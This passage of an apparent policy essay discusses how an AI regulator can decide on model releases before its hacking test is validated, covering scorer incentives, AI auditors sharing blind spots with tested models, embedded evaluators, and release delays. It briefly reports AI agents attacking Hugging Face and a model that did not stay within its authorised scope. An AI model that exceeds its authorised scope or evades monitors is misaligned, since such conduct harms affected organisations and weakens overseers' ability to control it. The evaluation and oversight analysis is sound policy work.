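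None of this shows that a developer has corrupted a suite, and Z.ai's reports led to real repairs. But developers have more reason to report a scorer that rejects their model's correct answers than one that accepts its wrong answers. The incentive is reversed on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer that wants its model cleared has no reason to tell the agency that the scorer missed a successful break-in. Outside reports prompted half of the task repairs in Terminal-Bench, but a regulator with a private hacking test should expect far less of this help.

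*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. The paper also simulates a market in which evaluators keep test content private. Privacy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that evaluators who keep their questions secret still need to check what those questions measure.

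### When AI models audit the tests

AI auditors are cheap enough to run after every change, but the models used as auditors may also be among those being evaluated. Buchanan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors and also tested both models. The two auditors agreed well on which tasks had which defects (0.80 after correction for chance), but two models with similar training could also agree because they misread a task in the same way.

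An error shared by the auditing model and the tested models would be hardest to notice when the scoring is too lenient. A model that mistakes an incomplete repair for a complete one may also fail to flag a test that accepts it. The SWE-bench Pro audit fits this pattern, with human engineers naming lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the review by AI agents. But the engineers were stricter in general, so the difference doesn't prove that the auditing and tested models make the same errors.

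The agency can protect itself by using an auditor from a different model family and having people check a random sample of the tasks that the auditor passes. The workflow passed 54 Terminal-Bench tasks, eight of which needed repair. A random sample of 20 would have contained about three of those eight. Finding no defects in such a sample would be only modest reassurance, because that result is still compatible with a defect rate of up to about 14%.

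### What to record for each version

The public accounts of Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ slightly. Terminal-Bench (2026) counts nine tasks that outside changes had affected, while Buchanan and colleagues count 12. Both report 28 changed tasks, but the page on Harbor, the platform that distributes the suite, lists 26. These discrepancies matter little on a coding leaderboard, but a developer challenging a decision to hold back its model would raise them.

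For every version of its test, the agency should keep at least:

- the version number and date, with a digital fingerprint of each item so that anyone can check which version produced a score
- each change and the evidence for it, who proposed and approved it, and any ties they have to a developer whose models take the test
- the software versions, the outside services, and the limits on time, memory and computing power
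- the scoring code and any grading model, with the results for the reference solution and for an agent that does nothing
- for each attempt, the model version, the harness, the exact input, everything the model produced, and whether the attempt ended in a pass, a wrong answer, a refusal, a timeout or an equipment failure
- the scores of the same models on the old and new versions, marked as reused, regraded or rerun
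- the items it removed, with reasons, and the known defects that nobody has fixed yet
- the current value of any safety threshold based on the score, and the results that the agency used to set it

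## Deciding about a model before validation is complete

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month, but the agency needs two more years to validate its hacking test. According to premise 4, the agency can't make any safety claim about the model until the test is validated. It still has to make a decision about the release, because allowing it is as much a decision as blocking it.

### What a negative result is worth

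A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe models it clears. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model has a dangerous capability, and the test's specificity is 90%. Out of a thousand models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. With a sensitivity of 95%, the test would clear five dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so a cleared model would have a 0.6% chance of being dangerous (5 out of 815). With a sensitivity of 50%, it would clear 50 dangerous models and the same 810 safe ones, and the chance would be 5.8% (50 out of 860).

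| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a negative result | Chance of danger after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Passing a test that misses half of all dangerous models lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 5.8%, which is some support for a safety claim. The test in the last row provides no support because it flags safe and dangerous models equally often. Premise 4 wrongly treats every unvalidated test as equally uninformative.

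The agency doesn't know which row applies. If it assumes a sensitivity of 95% but the true value is 50%, it underestimates the risk almost tenfold. If it considers those two values equally likely, the chance of danger after a negative result is 3.3%, more than five times what it would be with a test known to have 95% sensitivity. Not knowing the sensitivity therefore adds risk, which validation reduces.

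To measure sensitivity, the agency needs models known to be dangerous. If it finds ten and the test flags all of them, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, which would leave a 3.1% risk after a negative result. To be confident that the sensitivity is at least 95%, the agency would need the test to flag 59 dangerous models out of 59. For a capability that has only just appeared, only two or three such models may exist.

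The reliability of a positive result depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the agency raised the specificity to 99%, a positive result would mean an 85% chance that the model is dangerous, even at 50% sensitivity. The agency can therefore often justify restricting a model long before it can justify clearing one.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the proposed action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. It argues that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to pass process rules, because these help produce the missing evidence. The paper is replying to Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal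 policy". The two positions are closer than they look, because requiring a developer to give testers access is a much smaller commitment than banning its model and can reasonably rest on less evidence.

Casper and colleagues also warn against treating a lack of accidents as proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

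### Provisional acceptance

The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program gives applicants a single yes-or-no answer at the end. "It's like all of your eggs are in that basket," Lauren Oliva of the drug company Biogen said at a June 2026 briefing, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. Oliva belongs to the working group behind the Friends of Cancer Research proposal, which would add tiers so that the FDA could recognise a biomarker for limited uses while evidence accumulates. The last column of the table lists suggested equivalents for the agency's hacking test.

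| Tier | Evidence | Permitted use of a biomarker | Possible use of the hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The measurement is accurate and repeatable | Collecting data in trials | Publishing scores without a safety claim |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early evidence that the biomarker is relevant | Exploratory analysis | Choosing which models to study more closely |
| 3. Development qualification | An association with the outcome of interest | Lower-risk uses generally, higher-risk uses in a specific drug programme | Setting conditions for one model |
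| 4. Full qualification | Evidence strong enough for broad use | Any drug programme within the context of use | Clearing any model in the declared class |

Applicants could start at whichever tier their evidence supports. Different organisations could also do different parts of the work, which would suit AI evaluation. For example, a university could validate the scoring, and a government institute could later compare the scores with break-ins on realistic networks.

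The FDA can't introduce formal tiers on its own, because the current law defines qualification as a single decision based on a complete package of evidence. A new AI regulator could have tiers from the beginning.

Friends of Cancer Research sets no expiry date for the lower tiers, but a test of frontier models needs one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The agency could let a developer sell the new model to approved customers for six months, provided the model has no unsupervised internet access. The permission would end sooner if the model failed a verification check or the developer changed the model's harness.

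The main objection is that provisional permission tends to become permanent. Michael Montalto, now at the drug company Amgen, compares the tiers to accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it gathers the rest. Once a company is selling its product, it has less reason to hurry with the remaining evidence. An expiry date restores the incentive only if the agency is willing to withdraw a popular model. The agency can't withdraw an open-weight model, because people will have downloaded copies.

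### Precautionary classification

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Before settling the classification, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it named Astra its first Critical model and, according to Axios, limited access to the model's most powerful cyber tools.

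A precautionary rule of this kind reverses the burden of proof. Suppose the agency restricts any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. After a negative result from a test with 50% sensitivity, the chance is still 5.8%, so the restrictions stay. If the test had 95% sensitivity, a negative result would bring the chance below 2%, and the agency would lift the restrictions.

The drawback of this rule is that it restricts many safe models. With the weaker test, the agency would restrict all thousand models, including the 900 safe ones. With the better test, it would restrict only 185 and clear the other 815. Precaution lets the agency act before it has validated its test, but if validation never follows, the agency will keep restricting safe models that a validated test could clear.

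Saturation makes the problem worse because once the best models score near the maximum on a test, "cannot rule out" becomes true of every new top model. The top category would then include both models that need the strictest controls and models that are there only because the test is too easy for them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more continuous evaluation. He called on the industry to slow the advance of models, beginning with "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's, followed by coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that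 Anthropic compares the idea to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The hardest check in verification is comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Embedded evaluators could help most with this check because they can follow the model's training and internal use.

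Both companies have started. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Their terms differ considerably:

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assessing risks, with six staff inside the company | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
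| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Checking for four months whether models subvert human control | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
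| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has nearly carried out Amodei's first step with METR, but not with its other evaluators. It can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters reported that same week that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

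OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

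Critics object most to the companies' control over the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would give OpenAI less say over what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support its point. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

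Apollo did get one important protection. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team can publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then give less weight to a reassuring report, but they can't calculate how much less, because restricted access effectively lowers the assessment's sensitivity by an unknown amount.

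Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another concern. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is also working as an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

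Even evaluators with good access may not have time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated and spent six days on site. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. Apollo's six people have four months, during which the leading model typically changes two or three times.

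Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. In their scheme, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, the agency would have to treat a clean report from embedded evaluators as another negative result from a test of uncertain sensitivity.

The companies also still decide what to release. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that early policy actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he also called for mandatory third-party testing for four kinds of risk and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models.

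Illinois law requires annual outside audits from 2028. At the recent pace, the lead would change about seven times between audits, and the best models would improve by about one major generation. Annual audits are therefore too slow to clear individual models, but they could establish whether a developer tests every model properly and acts on the results, since those practices change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of division, with periodic reviews of governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes quickly.

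### Delaying the release

Waiting for better evidence is easier if the developer can delay the release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI did this while its rivals were still releasing models, which shows that how quickly developers replace their models is partly their choice.

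OpenAI's own safety tests have not always had this effect. Ayag reports in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* that three anonymous employees told the Washington Post the company hurried GPT-4o's tests to meet a May 2024 deadline. One said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

The GPT-6.1 case is limited evidence about deciding before validation is complete, because OpenAI had already seen the model misbehave. A positive result like that is a good reason to stop without further validation. If a model had passed every test, it would be harder to hold it back on the grounds that nobody had measured the tests' sensitivity.

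*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delay also harms people, using beta blockers as an example. The FDA approved the first of these heart drugs in 1968, three years after it was available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. It also predicts that large companies would survive an approval process but start-ups and university laboratories would not.

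How long a delay is worth accepting depends on the stakes. Suppose each month of delay withholds $1 billion in benefits, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $200 billion in damage. After a negative result from the test with 50% sensitivity, the expected damage from releasing the model is $11.6 billion. If the agency could raise the sensitivity to 95% and the model still passed, the expected damage would be only $1.2 billion. That improvement is worth about ten months of delay, so a three-week verification would be clearly justified, but a three-year validation would not. If a dangerous model would cause $2 trillion in damage, even the three-year validation would be worth the delay.

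People who think AI could cause a catastrophe and people who think of it as ordinary software can therefore agree about the test and still disagree about the delay. The benefit figure is also open to dispute. A patient without a beta blocker may have had no good alternative, but people waiting for a frontier model can keep using the previous one. During a delay, they miss only the new model's improvements over the old one. These are often small, but they could be large if the new model could help hospitals or software companies fix security holes that attackers are already using.

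The calculation also assumes that a delay prevents the damage. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model seven weeks later, the agency has gained seven weeks at most. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, citing Fortune, reports that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it did not rule out releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

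Competition can also lead companies to abandon promises to wait. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may only lose its influence over the others. But a regulator can't rely on a commitment that lapses when competitors are close, because that is also when a company is most tempted to cut its testing short. The embedded evaluators depend on voluntary commitments too, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cites as a reason for its pilot, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

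An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would address this by having developers pause together when a model fails a set of evaluations and resume only once it meets safety thresholds. It has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire one auditor whose findings bind them all, or pause because the law requires it.

The legal version is the hardest to abandon, but it also needs the best evidence. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own internal tests without convincing anyone else. A government that forced every developer to stop would have to defend its test against companies with billions of dollars at stake, and their lawyers would ask how often the test flags safe models. The government could answer that question by validating the test's specificity before its sensitivity.
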